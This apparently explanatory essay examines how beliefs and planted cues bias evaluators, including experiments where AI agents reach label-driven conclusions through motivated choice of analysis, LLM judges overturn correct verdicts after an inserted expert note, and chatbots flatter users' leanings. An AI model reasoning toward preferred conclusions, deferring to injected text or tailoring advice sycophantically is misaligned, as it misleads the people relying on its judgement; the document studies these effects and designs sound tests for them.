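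They also used the assistant too little. Their first estimates pointed to the right answer 62% of the time and their final ones 66%, while the assistant was right 76% of the time. The freelancers in the other experiment ended up almost exactly as accurate as GPT-4, possibly because people trust their knowledge of Lojban less than their judgment of faces.

Language models also respond to information about who wrote something and when. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), researchers asked models to choose between two answers and swapped the labels without changing the answers. The models preferred answers labelled as written in 2025 to those labelled 1950. They also favoured answers labelled as written by a human over those labelled as written by a language model, and the language model label over an unknown source.

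Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, had model judges compare two summaries of the same document, one by a language model and one by older software that extracts sentences. They hid the source labels, showed the true ones, swapped them or replaced them with meaningless badges. Labels and badges changed the judges' explanations as well as their rankings, so a judge's stated reasons may be a poor guide to whether a label influenced it. Because the texts stay the same, these experiments isolate the effect of beliefs about a source, but they don't vary what the judge believes about the subject of the text.

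### The same data with different labels

In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) gave AI agents, which are language models that can write and run code, an invented set of 20,000 health records and asked whether an exposure caused throat cancer. The numbers were identical across runs, but the file described the exposure as COVID-19 vaccination in some runs, regular alcohol use in others and "exposure X" in the rest.

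The four agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and the Chinese model GLM-5.2. Yang had first measured their beliefs by asking which of two claims was more likely, in 162 comparisons for each subject. All four ranked alcohol as the most likely cause of throat cancer and vaccination as the least likely.

He built two tasks the same way. In one, agents examined election returns labeled as coming from the United States, Venezuela or "country X" and decided whether fraud had shifted the margin by more than half a percentage point. In the other, they used 843 historical cases, expert assessments and simulation results to decide whether an invasion would probably succeed. The invasion was labeled as China invading Taiwan, Turkey invading Cyprus, or "state A" invading an unnamed island. Each agent analyzed ten versions of each task's data five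 times under each label, for a total of 1,800 runs.

The health records could plausibly be analyzed in more than one way. Yang made the exposure harmful, so that an analysis adjusting only for patients' characteristics before the exposure would find that the exposure multiplied the odds of cancer by 1.8 to 1.9. The records also included doctor's visits and medications from after the exposure. Adjusting for these, which is a mistake here, makes the harm look smaller. In 600 further runs, he made the exposure harmless, and the same mistake made it look harmful.

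The table shows how much more often agents concluded that the exposure caused cancer when the label was alcohol than when it was vaccination.

| Agent | Gap when the exposure was harmful | Gap when it was harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84 points | 24 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 70 points | 44 points |
| GLM-5.2 | 88 points | 56 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 6 points |

For the first three agents, the results for "exposure X" fell between those for the other two labels in both versions. The other tasks showed a similar order. Agents estimated more fraud in Venezuela than in the United States and rated success as more likely for Turkey than for China. GPT-5.6 Sol's yes-or-no answers depended on the label only in the election task.

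Yang gives enough figures for GLM-5.2 to compare the effect of the label with the effect of the truth. These are the shares of runs in which it concluded that the exposure caused cancer, with 50 runs behind each figure:

| | Alcohol | Vaccination | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure harmful | 100% | 12% | 88 |
| Exposure harmless | 74% | 18% | 56 |
| Difference | 26 | −6 | |

Changing the label moved GLM-5.2's answer by 72 percentage points on average, while changing the truth moved it by 10. With the vaccination label, it was no more likely to report harm when there was harm than when there was none. In the security-camera experiment, by contrast, the truth mattered far more than the planted opinion. But Yang designed his data to support conflicting analyses so that beliefs could influence the answer. GLM-5.2 also had the largest gaps of any agent in his experiment.

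GPT-5.6 Sol's answers depended least on the label, but they weren't the most accurate. The model wrongly reported harm in about a third of the runs with harmless exposures, compared with 12% for Claude Opus 4.8.

#### How the agents reached their answers

Yang also recorded the agents' steps. When the exposure was harmful, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 4.5 more commands for vaccination and 1.1 for alcohol after first running the correct analysis. It ended up preferring an analysis with the misleading variables in 66% of vaccination runs and 6% of alcohol runs. When the exposure was harmless, so that those variables exaggerated the harm, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GLM-5.2 sometimes preferred them for alcohol but never for vaccination. Yang sees this reversal as suggestive evidence of motivated reasoning, because an honest view about which variables belong in the analysis shouldn't depend on the result.

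The choice of analysis doesn't fully explain the answers. In vaccination runs with a harmful exposure, Gemini 3.5 Flash chose an analysis with the misleading variables only 8% of the time, yet it answered "no" at least 70% of the time. In most of the runs where it answered "no", it must have chosen an analysis without those variables and still not concluded that vaccination caused cancer.

More explicit instructions narrowed the gap. Yang first told GLM-5.2 that he wanted the total causal effect, then also labelled the visits and medications as coming after the exposure. The model's rate of correct "yes" answers rose from 12% to 28% and then 46% with the vaccination label but stayed at 100% with the alcohol label, so a gap of 54 points remained.

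#### What the label changes

The agents already thought that alcohol causes throat cancer, and the label "alcohol" made that belief relevant to the data. Yang controlled which of their existing priors applied, but didn't induce a new one.

The label therefore introduces everything else a model associates with it, as well as the belief. For example, developers may train a model to be careful with claims that vaccines are dangerous. The model might then avoid making such a claim even if it thought the claim was probably true, which would violate the exclusion assumption. Agents may also have learned about the real 2024 elections in the United States and Venezuela, and an analyst with that knowledge could reasonably interpret the same returns differently.

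Yang found that when agents' beliefs differed more between labels, their conclusions did too, but this comparison rests on only twelve combinations of agent and task. His measure of belief also has a ceiling. Each pair of claims came up 54 times, so an agent that finds alcohol slightly more suspicious than vaccination could choose alcohol every time and get the same score as an agent that is certain. We can't use such scores to estimate how much a given change in belief changes an agent's conclusion.

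### Planting a verdict in the prompt

Other researchers insert a sentence into the prompt of a language model acting as a judge. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) did this with judges that could run code and inspect files to check whether another AI agent had completed its task. Automatic tests established whether it actually had. The inserted sentence claimed that an expert had already reviewed the work and was confident that it failed, or that it succeeded.

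The note always contradicted the verdict the judge had given without it. Across four judges and five sets of tasks, the note overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the main judge, it overturned 18% of correct verdicts and 30% of incorrect ones. At those rates, a judge that was right 80% of the time without the note would be right about 72% of the time with it.

Some of these reversals would have happened without any note. Brown and colleagues took the majority verdict from three runs each time, which reduces random variation but doesn't remove it. If a judge gives the correct verdict on an item in 60% of runs, three fresh runs will produce a wrong majority 35% of the time. A third set of runs without the note would have shown how many reversals to subtract.

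In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to rate 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt presented the text as a revision and gave a made-up earlier score, drawn at random from below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower ratings than they did without this information. Claude 4.5 Sonnet lowered its ratings the most, by 0.71 points on average, while Llama-3.1-8B's ratings barely changed.

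It isn't clear that the models were adjusting towards the earlier score. In a closer test, GPT-4.1 rated a piece of creative writing 5.0 without the extra information and about 4.4 with it, and an earlier score of 1.0 had almost the same effect as one of 3.9. On a summary, higher earlier scores did lead to somewhat higher ratings. Perhaps GPT-4.1 mainly responded to the hint that the text had failed before. All the planted scores were failing ones, so the experiment has no passing score to compare them with.

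The same researchers used 219 messages that people had labeled as complying or not complying with a company's rules. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76% to 68% when a wrong label was planted in the prompt. Telling it to disregard such information removed the drop. For the summary, the same warning barely changed the effect of the planted scores.

These experiments measure something narrower than an agreement effect. An evaluator who reads in a briefing that licensing works has to connect that belief to the memo herself. If she instead sees a planted verdict that the memo is bad, she may lower her score in deference to another judge, without having changed her mind about licensing.

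A briefing about past cases can push ratings in two directions. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) varied the facts of earlier cases separately from their recorded outcomes, and found that the two had opposite effects on a model's decision about a new case. Recorded approvals can make another approval more likely, while strong earlier cases can make the new one look weak by comparison. A briefing that describes a successful licensing scheme in detail might therefore lead a model to rate licensing higher and the memo's evidence lower.

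### Rating the same item under both briefings

A researcher can have the same language model rate the same memo under opposite briefings by opening a fresh conversation for each one. She can't do this with a person, who would remember the first briefing. She can also repeat the process with the model many times to average out random variation.

A briefing can push some beliefs the wrong way, and the average for a human panel can conceal this. With a model, the researcher can find these cases by measuring the change in belief separately for each briefing and each wording of the question. She can also ask about the belief in one conversation and collect the rating in another, so that the question doesn't reveal the purpose. The model also can't detect after 40 memos that the briefings are no more accurate than chance.

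All of this depends on starting a new conversation for each judgement. Temkit (2026), cited in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, found that the tone of earlier turns in a conversation shifted judgements of the same item across 12 models. The shift was largest on items the models were unsure about, much as context mattered more for forensic examiners when the evidence was unclear.

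However, running one model a thousand times gives a precise answer only about that model, and the four agents in Yang's study differed widely. Repeated ratings also can't make up for having too few memos. Kapetanovic and colleagues attempted 24,000 ratings with Claude 4.5 Sonnet but used only 20 texts, so the average drop of 0.71 points has a plausible range of about 0.25 to 1.14. A ministry would learn more from rating 200 memos ten times each than from rating 20 memos a hundred times each.

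### Is a sentence in a prompt a belief?

A persuasive briefing may change what a person believes, but a language model may instead treat it as an instruction about how to answer. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes this ambiguity in an experiment where Google's Gemini was told it was Qwen, another model. The prompt might have changed what Gemini believed about itself, or Gemini might have been following instructions.

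This is the model's version of a demand effect, and it may be more serious than the human one. Developers train models to do what the prompt asks, while many online survey participants don't notice what the researcher is testing.

Two findings favour the view that prompts can change beliefs. Brown and colleagues found that telling the judge an error was present influenced it much more than telling it to check for the error. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) tested 18 models on different ways of stating a belief and found that models trained to follow instructions adopted the stated belief *less* readily than models without that training. We'd expect the opposite if models adopted beliefs only because they were following instructions.

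Neither finding settles the question. An obedient judge would also respond more to an assertion than to a request to check, because only the assertion hints at the answer someone wants. A better test would compare the assertion with a direct order to report the error. Training models to follow instructions may also change how they handle claims in a prompt for reasons unrelated to obedience.

Other results from Brown and colleagues suggest that the judges were obeying the note. In 67% to 75% of the harmful reversals by the two Claude judges, the judge investigated, stated the correct conclusion and then gave the note's verdict instead. If that share applies to Claude Sonnet 4.6's overall rate of 18%, about 12 of the 18 percentage points came from cases where the judge had apparently not accepted the note's claim about the evidence. The note also had about twice as much effect in the system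 prompt, where developers put their instructions, as in the middle of the record the judge was inspecting. Adding a line that told the judge not to defer to earlier verdicts cut the rate from 18% to 5%.

A careful judge might defer because it reasonably suspects that an expert noticed something it missed, rather than out of obedience. Brown and colleagues also relied on other language models to classify the reversals, and a judge's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its verdict. Still, dividing the change in verdicts by the change in belief would be misleading for these judges, because much of the note's effect on verdicts seems not to come from changing their beliefs.

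A researcher can look for signs that a briefing changed more than a model's stated answer. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) measures both a model's stated beliefs and the actions it chooses when given tools. For licensing, she could ask the belief question in several wordings, ask for the expected number of accidents, and have the model divide an imaginary safety budget. If only the directly stated answer changes, the model is probably repeating the briefing. Consistent answers would be stronger evidence of a changed belief, but a model that was thoroughly acting as if it held the belief would give them too.

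Training a belief into a model removes the need for a briefing in the prompt. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) compares this approach with prompts that range from a one-sentence statement of the belief to a description of a person followed by 32 sample replies. But even training on neutral material made two of the models 33 and 23 percentage points less likely to suggest that distressed users seek help, because they had learned to talk like a person. Comparing a model trained to favour licensing with the untrained original would mix such side effects with the effect of the belief. It would be better to train two copies of the same model on opposite beliefs, using material of the same kind and length, and have both rate the same memos.

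## How could the method be applied to AI policy advice whose results cannot be observed?

A ministry can measure how much its panelists raise their scores for advice they agree with, even if it never learns whether the policies would have worked. The study described here and its numbers are invented, but it uses precautions based on the earlier experiments.

### A study with sixty evaluators

The ministry selects eight AI policy choices that its evaluators have rarely thought about. One is whether AI developers should hire their own safety auditors or have a regulator assign them. Licensing would be a poor subject because most specialists already have a view on it, and a short briefing wouldn't change that view much. For each choice, an AI system writes a separate memo recommending each option, and the ministry then allows no further changes to the memos.

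Staff also write two briefings on each choice. One reports that a respected specialist in auditing favours assignment by a regulator, and the other reports that an equally respected specialist favours letting developers choose. Both reports are true, but each leaves out the other specialist. The briefings give conclusions with very little argument, so that they don't teach evaluators anything that would help them judge the memo. A small separate group tests the briefings first, stating its beliefs before and after reading them. If a pair of briefings barely changes anyone's mind, or moves some readers away from the view they read about, the ministry replaces it.

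Sixty evaluators then rate eight memos each, one on each choice. A computer assigns them at random to three groups.

| Group | Evaluators | Order of events for each memo |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing first | 24 | Briefing, memo, rating |
| Briefing last | 24 | Memo, briefing, rating |
| No briefing | 12 | Memo, rating |

The memo an evaluator reads for each choice and the briefing that comes with it are also assigned at random. Each evaluator who gets briefings receives four that support the memo they come with and four that oppose it, and each memo gets both kinds equally often.

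Right after each briefing, evaluators say how likely they think it is that assigned auditors would do better. This question is the manipulation check, and it is asked among a few others about auditing to make it less conspicuous. Evaluators then score how well the memo's reasoning supports its recommendation, from 0 to 10. They list the memo's weaknesses only after scoring, because listing them earlier could change the score. When the study ends, the ministry shows everyone both briefings on every choice.

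Suppose that in the briefing-first group, memos score 0.6 points higher with a supporting briefing than with an opposing one, and that switching the briefing changes the beliefs of 60% of evaluators. Dividing the 0.6-point difference by that 60% gives an agreement effect of 1 point.

The group without briefings shows how the panel scores advice when evaluators have only their own prior beliefs. It can also give a rough idea of whether agreement raises scores or disagreement lowers them, which comparing two opposite briefings can't do. Twelve people are enough for that, and the main estimate doesn't depend on them.

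### Memos with planted errors

Nobody can say which of the sixteen memos gives the right advice, but the ministry can have a specialist write a worse version of each one. She adds one serious mistake and keeps the recommendation, length and tone the same. She might report a 4% rise in costs as 40% and base an argument on it, or draw a conclusion about large developers from figures on small ones. Half of each memo's evaluators read the original and half read the flawed version.

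The difference between the two versions' scores measures truth-tracking. The intact memos may contain AI errors that nobody caught, but these appear in both versions and cancel out. The planted errors must be unrelated to anything the briefings mention, or a briefing could lead its readers to the mistake. Two specialists who haven't already seen the flawed versions should also confirm that they can find the planted errors and agree on how serious each one is.

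Planted errors can also show whether agreeing with a memo makes evaluators less likely to report its mistakes, which scores can't show. Suppose 60% of evaluators list the planted error among the memo's weaknesses after a briefing that opposed the memo, but only 40% do after one that supported it. The second group probably reported it less often because they read less critically. But some may have noticed the error and decided not to mention it, so the ministry could ask directly at the end whether the cost figure was right.

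This measure of truth-tracking covers mistakes in reasoning, and a well-reasoned memo can still recommend a policy that fails. Developers may respond in a way the memo doesn't account for, for example, and no evaluator could find that out by checking the text. Planted mistakes may also be easier to spot than natural ones, because someone wrote them to be found. The ministry could plant mistakes of varying difficulty and report the results separately for each level.

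### Briefing some evaluators after they have read the memo

An evaluator may give a higher score to a memo she agrees with because she reads it less critically, or because she reads it fairly but likes its conclusion. For evaluators briefed after reading the memo, the briefing can affect only how they remember and score it. The ministry takes the memo away from everyone before the rating so that this group can't reread it with the new belief in mind.

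The order test by Little and Nunnari used the same comparison to look for motivated reasoning. In an older precedent, *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) gave pairs of participants a legal case in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. According to Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, both members of a pair read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case. They predicted the judge's award, which was $30,560, and said what settlement they thought was fair. They then had 30 minutes to settle, and paid legal fees for every five minutes without a deal.

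Some participants learned whether they were the plaintiff or the defendant before they read the case. Others learned it after reading and making their predictions, just before bargaining. Everyone knew their side when they bargained, so ordinary self-interest should have affected both groups about equally. But pairs who had known their side while reading were less likely to settle. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) attributes the bias to selective evaluation of information.

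*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports a later experiment with the same case, in which 26 pairs of business students knew their roles from the start and got no special instructions. Both sides read identical documents and had an incentive to predict the judge's award accurately. Plaintiffs still expected the award to be $21,783 higher than defendants did, and 35% of the pairs failed to settle.

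The effect of order may be smaller than the 1995 experiment suggested. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Participants who knew their role while reading again settled less often, but the difference was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis favoured the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner count the replication as successful, though that seems generous. They also found that participants' self-serving weighing of the legal arguments statistically accounted for the whole effect of role on settlement.

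Evaluators could also rate the importance of each argument in the memo, so that the ministry can see which arguments they consider more or less important when the briefing changes. Participants in the 1995 study rated 16 arguments this way, eight favouring each side, but they did so after the bargaining, when some may have been justifying the result to themselves. The ministry should therefore collect the ratings before any evaluator learns how others scored the memo.

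The experiment assigned participants roles rather than beliefs, as with the forensic experts who thought they were working for one side. It is a precedent for varying the order, but we can't use it to estimate how large the agreement effect of a briefing would be. Participants who learned their role late had also already written down a prediction, and may have stuck to it for consistency. The ministry should therefore collect only one score per memo, after the evaluator has seen everything.

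The study also has to measure uptake separately in each group, because a memo can change people's minds and evaluators who have just read one may be harder to persuade with a briefing. Suppose the gap in ratings is 0.6 points when the briefing comes before the memo and 0.24 when it comes after. If uptake is 60% in both groups, dividing each gap by uptake gives agreement effects of 1 and 0.4, and reading seems to account for more than half of the total. But if uptake is only 40% when the briefing comes after the memo, the effect in that group is 0.6, and reading accounts for less than half.

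If evaluators mostly read unfairly, the ministry should keep its own opinion from them until they have finished the memo. If they mostly score unfairly, the ministry could ask narrower questions, such as whether the figures support the third paragraph, so that scores depend less on whether evaluators like the conclusion.

### Why the adviser must not see the briefing

Letting evaluators question the AI system would be more realistic than having them read a finished memo. But their questions would reveal what they believe, and the system might adapt its advice to match.

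In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) measured how strongly an ordinary chatbot favors arguments that support the user's leaning. They gave 1,500 participants ten decisions each from a set of 30, including how to invest, how much to give away and which public policies to support. Participants said which way they were leaning and then either talked to a chatbot or decided without one. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a given argument when it supported the participant's leaning than when it opposed it. When the researchers prompted the chatbot to be more sycophantic, the gap rose to 59 points.

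If the ministry's evaluators talked to such a system after their briefings, the two groups would receive different arguments. The difference between their ratings would then reflect both the agreement effect and the difference in advice. It isn't clear in which direction this would distort the result. In an earlier experiment, people rated sycophantic answers higher than other answers, but Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one.

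Conversation could also undo the briefing. Despite its one-sided arguments, the ordinary chatbot pulled the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that the chatbot supplied enough new information to outweigh its flattery, although 82% of the 249 researchers they surveyed had predicted the opposite result. The ministry's two groups of evaluators might therefore hold quite different beliefs after their briefings but much more similar ones after 20 minutes of conversation. Dividing by uptake measured before the conversation would then understate the agreement effect.

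So the ministry has the system write each memo before the study starts, with memory of past conversations switched off and nothing about the reader in the prompt. It can study live conversation separately by having evaluators with opposite briefings question the system, then asking people who had no briefing to rate the advice in the transcripts. If these readers rate the two groups' transcripts differently, the gap would show how much the conversation had changed the advice. Kassin and colleagues similarly had neutral observers listen to their recordings.

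#### Testing the adviser as well as the evaluators

A ministry that relies on an AI adviser will want to know how much the adviser tailors its advice to the user. Egorov and Sonin (2026) model this mathematically in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*. In their model, the AI has more information than the user about some fact that matters to her. Its objective includes both accuracy and how well off she feels, so it tilts its advice towards what she would like to be true. A user who doesn't expect the tilt mistakes the flattery for information. A user who expects it can allow for it, but she still learns less because the advice responds less to the facts.

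Egorov and Sonin show that researchers can work out how responsive the AI is to the facts even when they can't change the facts. The method is to vary what the user says she wants separately from what she says she believes. A simplified example, which isn't their model, shows how this could be possible. Suppose the adviser gives the probability that licensing works according to this rule:

$$\text{answer} = w \times \text{evidence} + (1-w) \times \text{user's belief} + \text{tilt}$$

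The ministry writes to the adviser as an official who wants licensing and is 30% confident that it works, and the adviser answers 62%. In a fresh conversation, it writes as an official who wants licensing just as much but is 70% confident, and the adviser answers 74%. The stated belief rose by 40 points and the answer by 12, so the weight on the user's belief is 0.3 and the weight on the evidence is 0.7. If the official in a third conversation is 30% confident but opposes licensing, perhaps because of the cost, and the adviser answers 52%, then the official's preference alone changes the answer by 10 points. The ministry doesn't need to know which answer the evidence supports, because the evidence is the same in all three conversations.

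The calculation relies heavily on the assumption that the two weights add up to one. An adviser that answers 60% to everybody ignores the user's belief, so the formula would give it a weight of 1 on the evidence, even though it ignores the evidence too. The ministry could test for this by adding questions where it can change the facts, such as an invented country with a file of accident records, and checking whether the answers change with the file.

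In Egorov and Sonin's model, the distortion does the most harm when users' wishes and beliefs conflict. If that holds for real systems, tests with typical partisans, who believe that their preferred policy works, would miss the worst cases. The test should also include people whose wishes and beliefs conflict, such as an official who thinks licensing would work but opposes it, even if such people are rare.

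Thaler and Wang (2026), in *AI-Induced Confirmation Bias*, have registered an experiment on a related question, with people receiving the advice. Their plan is to have an AI system interview 1,000 participants for five minutes about President Trump's policies on trade and the economy. Participants then predict whether his approval ratings on these subjects will rise over the next month. About 392 will get help from an assistant that can read their interview, another 392 will get help from one that can't, and 200 will get none. (The other 16 choose for themselves.)

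The researchers expect that when the assistant can read the interviews, its predictions will differ more between people who think approval will rise and people who think it will fall. They expect the participants' own final predictions to differ more as well. They will also generate the prediction the assistant would have made for each person under the opposite memory setting. The registration is dated August 27, 2026, and contains no results. The experiment is scheduled to run until September 30.

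Thaler and Wang randomly assign which users get an AI with memory, but not what those users believe. They compare the gap between optimists and pessimists with and without memory, and the random assignment means that differences in knowledge between the two groups shouldn't affect that comparison. The study will show how access to a user's views affects the advice and her beliefs, but not whether people rate the same advice more highly when they agree with it.

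### What the study costs

The number of evaluators depends on how much ratings vary and how small an effect the ministry wants to detect. Suppose ratings of a memo have a standard deviation of 2, and the agreement effect is 1 point. Researchers usually want 80% power, which means an 80% chance of getting a statistically significant result if the effect is real. If each evaluator rates one memo and everyone believes the briefing, each of the two groups needs about

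$$\frac{2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 2^2}{1^2} \approx 63$$

people, or 64 with a small correction for having to estimate the spread. With uptake of 60%, the ministry has to detect a difference of 0.6 points instead of 1. The required number rises with the square of the reduction, to 64 / 0.6² = 178 per group, or 356 altogether. At 30% uptake it would be about 711 per group. Improving the briefings can therefore save more than recruiting does. Raising uptake from 60% to 80% would cut each group from 178 to 100.

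A ministry is unlikely to find 356 AI policy specialists willing to take part. It needs far fewer if each person rates several memos, because it can then adjust for differences in how generous the evaluators are and how good the memos are. If these differences account for half the variance in ratings, the ministry needs about 175 ratings in total, which 22 people could provide by rating eight memos each. The invented study therefore has 24 evaluators in each of its two briefed groups.

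Twenty-two specialists may still be too few if the effect of agreement varies widely among them. If the effect averages 1 point but has a standard deviation of 1 across specialists, power falls from 80% to about two-thirds, because the result depends on which specialists took part. Eight policy choices may also be too few if the effect varies widely from one choice to another.

#### The cost of finding a difference between effects

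Comparing briefing first with briefing last requires much more data. The ministry wants to know whether one agreement effect is larger than the other, and statisticians call this difference an *interaction*. If the effects are 1 and 0.6, the difference between them is 0.4, half their average of 0.8.

To estimate the average effect, the ministry compares one half of the ratings with the other half. To estimate how the effect differs between timings, it has to split the ratings into quarters, calculate a gap within each timing and subtract one gap from the other. This doubles the margin of error. The difference it is looking for is also half as large as the average effect, so the margin of error is four times as large relative to what is being estimated. Because the margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the ministry needs 4² = 16 times as many people. In this example, 34 evaluators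 would be enough to estimate the average effect, but estimating the difference between timings requires about 545.

Thaler and Wang face the same difficulty because both of their main hypotheses are about interactions. If participants' predictions have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points and half the participants are optimists, their sample can reliably detect only differences of at least 7 to 10 points in how far apart the two sides end up. Memory's effect could easily be smaller than that and still matter for an assistant with hundreds of millions of users.

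Suppose that each memo, with its briefing and questions, takes 45 minutes, and that a specialist costs $150 an hour.

| What the ministry wants to know | Memos per person | People | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement effect | 1 | 356 | 267 | $40,000 |
| Agreement effect | 8 | 22 | 132 | $20,000 |
| Difference between timings | 8 | 545 | 3,270 | $490,000 |

The sixty-person study would take 360 hours and cost $54,000, plus the time to write the briefings and check the errors. That is a reasonable amount of expert time, since the freelancers in the experiment by Recchia and colleagues spent about 1,700 hours on research. But the study would show only roughly whether evaluators read unfairly or score unfairly. The ministry could answer that question much more cheaply with members of the public. Thaler and Wang's bonuses for all 1,000 participants, for example, will total at most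 $2,000. The ministry would then have to assume that specialists divide their bias between reading and scoring in roughly the same way as the public does.

If money is short, the study should drop the briefing-last group first. It should keep the planted errors, because they require no extra ratings and a truth-tracking effect of 2 points is easy to detect.

### Correcting the panel's ratings

The ministry can then use its estimate to adjust the panel's ordinary ratings. For example, two equally sound memos might cover different subjects, with 70% of the panel already agreeing with memo A's recommendation and 30% with memo B's. Under the invented rating rule, in which a sound memo scores 7 and agreement adds 1, memo A averages 7.7 and memo B 7.3. Subtracting 1 point from every rating by someone who agreed brings both averages to 7.0.

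Subtracting the raw gap of 1.8 would lower memo A to 6.44 and memo B to 6.76, which turns a 0.4-point bias in favour of the majority's view into a 0.32-point bias against it.

Without an experiment, the ministry could get the wrong number even if it compared people who agree with a memo to people who disagree with the same memo. This comparison removes differences in quality between memos, and under the invented rule it would give the right number, exactly 1. But it fails if the two groups differ in other ways. Suppose informed evaluators have correct priors and score sound memos 8 and unsound ones 4, while uninformed evaluators have wrong priors and score every memo 6. Nobody raises a score because they agree. The informed evaluators agree with a sound memo and score it 2 points higher than the uninformed evaluators do. The uninformed evaluators agree with an unsound memo and score it 2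 points higher than the informed evaluators do. The ministry would find a gap of 2 on every memo, although the agreement effect is zero.

Even the experimental estimate has a wide margin of error. A study with 80% power to detect an effect of 1 point typically produces a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3 to 1.7. That is precise enough to compare memos A and B. The share of evaluators who agree differs by 40 percentage points between them, so an error of 0.7 in the estimate distorts the comparison by 0.28 points, which is less than the original 0.4. The estimate is too imprecise to decide between memos that are a tenth of a point apart. To narrow the interval to plus or minus 0.2, the ministry would need about 12 times as many people.

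Subtracting the estimate is safe only if the ratings are meant to measure the memo's quality. If the ministry has asked for the probability that the recommendation is right, evaluators can reasonably use their prior beliefs, and removing the whole effect would discard some of their knowledge. The correction also assumes that agreement raises the ratings of unsound memos about as much as those of sound ones. If it adds 1.5 points to unsound memos and 0.5 to sound ones, subtracting 1 leaves unsound memos that evaluators agree with rated half a point too high, and sound ones half a point too low. The ministry could detect a large difference using the planted errors, but it couldn't apply separate corrections because it doesn't know which of its real memos are unsound.

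The correction suits averages across a panel better than individual scores. Some members may add 2 points for agreement and others none, so subtracting 1 from each score could correct the average but would leave every one of those scores wrong. The correction also relies on evaluators reporting their priors honestly before they see the memo. An evaluator who knows that the ministry will subtract a point from her rating of advice she agrees with can claim to disagree with it. Finally, the correction assumes that strong convictions affect ratings in the same way as beliefs from a briefing, which the study can't confirm.

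Another option is to reduce the agreement effect before anyone gives a score. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock and colleagues asked about half of their 49 plaintiff-defendant pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case before predicting the judge's award. The gap between plaintiffs' and defendants' predictions was $4,676 in these pairs, compared with $21,783 in the others. Only 4% of these pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others. With so few pairs, the true reduction in the gap could be anywhere from about $3,000 to $31,000.

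The instructions also told plaintiffs that awards are often lower than they expect, and told defendants that awards are often higher. This could have moved their predictions without making them think harder about the case. But the researchers had found earlier that just telling people about the bias made no difference. People expected the other side to be biased and seemed to think they were immune.

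The ministry could ask evaluators to list the weaknesses of every memo before scoring it, including ones they like. This would take a few minutes per memo and wouldn't require an estimate of anyone's bias. To test whether this works on policy advice, the ministry would have to compare the agreement effect with and without the list. That difference is another interaction effect, and estimating it could require several hundred evaluators.

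## Is it acceptable to plant beliefs in evaluators?

The main ways of inducing a prior mislead people to different degrees. In the hypothetical ministry study, each evaluator knows the opinion of only one of the two auditing specialists until the study ends, and the ministry wants her to draw a conclusion that the two opinions together wouldn't support. Researchers in other studies have told outright lies, such as that a suspect had confessed.

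| Practice | Example | What the evaluator wrongly believes |
|---|---|---|
| False evidence | An invented trial in which licences reduced accidents | That the trial took place |
| False account of her role | A claim that she is advising a minister who supports licensing | That she has this client |
| True but one-sided evidence | One specialist's real opinion without the other's | That expert opinion leans one way |
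| Disclosed random draw | The same opinion, with a note that a coin toss selected it | Nothing |

Gneezy (2026), in *Experimental methods*, distinguishes lying from deception. A lie is a statement the speaker believes is false. A statement deceives when it changes someone's beliefs in a way the speaker thinks is untrue, even if the statement is accurate. In his example, a 58-year-old man says his age is closer to 50 than to 40, and a stranger concludes that he is in his late forties. The ministry's one-sided briefing works the same way, so by this definition it deceives evaluators without lying to them.

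Many experimental economists are more lenient. Gneezy quotes Hertwig and Ortmann, who see a consensus across disciplines that researchers may withhold their hypotheses and the range of experimental conditions. The missing specialist is harder to classify, because her opinion is both a detail of the design and evidence about auditing.

A false role is of little use to the ministry because it can change scores through loyalty alone. Disclosing the draw is honest, but evaluators who reason well will ignore the draw. The ministry's main choice is therefore between false evidence and one-sided evidence.

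### Beliefs that outlast the correction

Researchers who mislead participants usually *debrief* them afterwards to correct the false impression. *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975) found that this can fail. In two experiments with 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates, all female, participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones. The researchers told them that they had done well or badly, then explained that these results had been fixed in advance. *Perseverance of Social Theories* (Anderson, Lepper and Ross, 1980) reports that participants understood and accepted the correction, but the false results still influenced how they rated their own ability. People who had watched a participant get her result and heard the correction also kept a false impression of her.

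Anderson and colleagues then tested beliefs about the world. In their second experiment, 60 Stanford students read two short case histories, one of a successful firefighter and one of an unsuccessful one. Half the students read that the successful man preferred taking risks and the unsuccessful man was cautious, and the other half read the reverse. The researchers later told two-thirds of the students that both cases were invented and that chance had decided which pattern they saw. Before being told this, half of that group had written an explanation of the pattern.

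Everyone then estimated how often successful and unsuccessful firefighters would choose the risky option on a test. The table shows the percentage for successful firefighters minus the percentage for unsuccessful ones.

| | Saw the risk-taker succeed | Saw the cautious man succeed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 54.0 | −57.4 | 111.4 |
| Correction, no explanation written | 39.5 | −14.0 | 53.5 |
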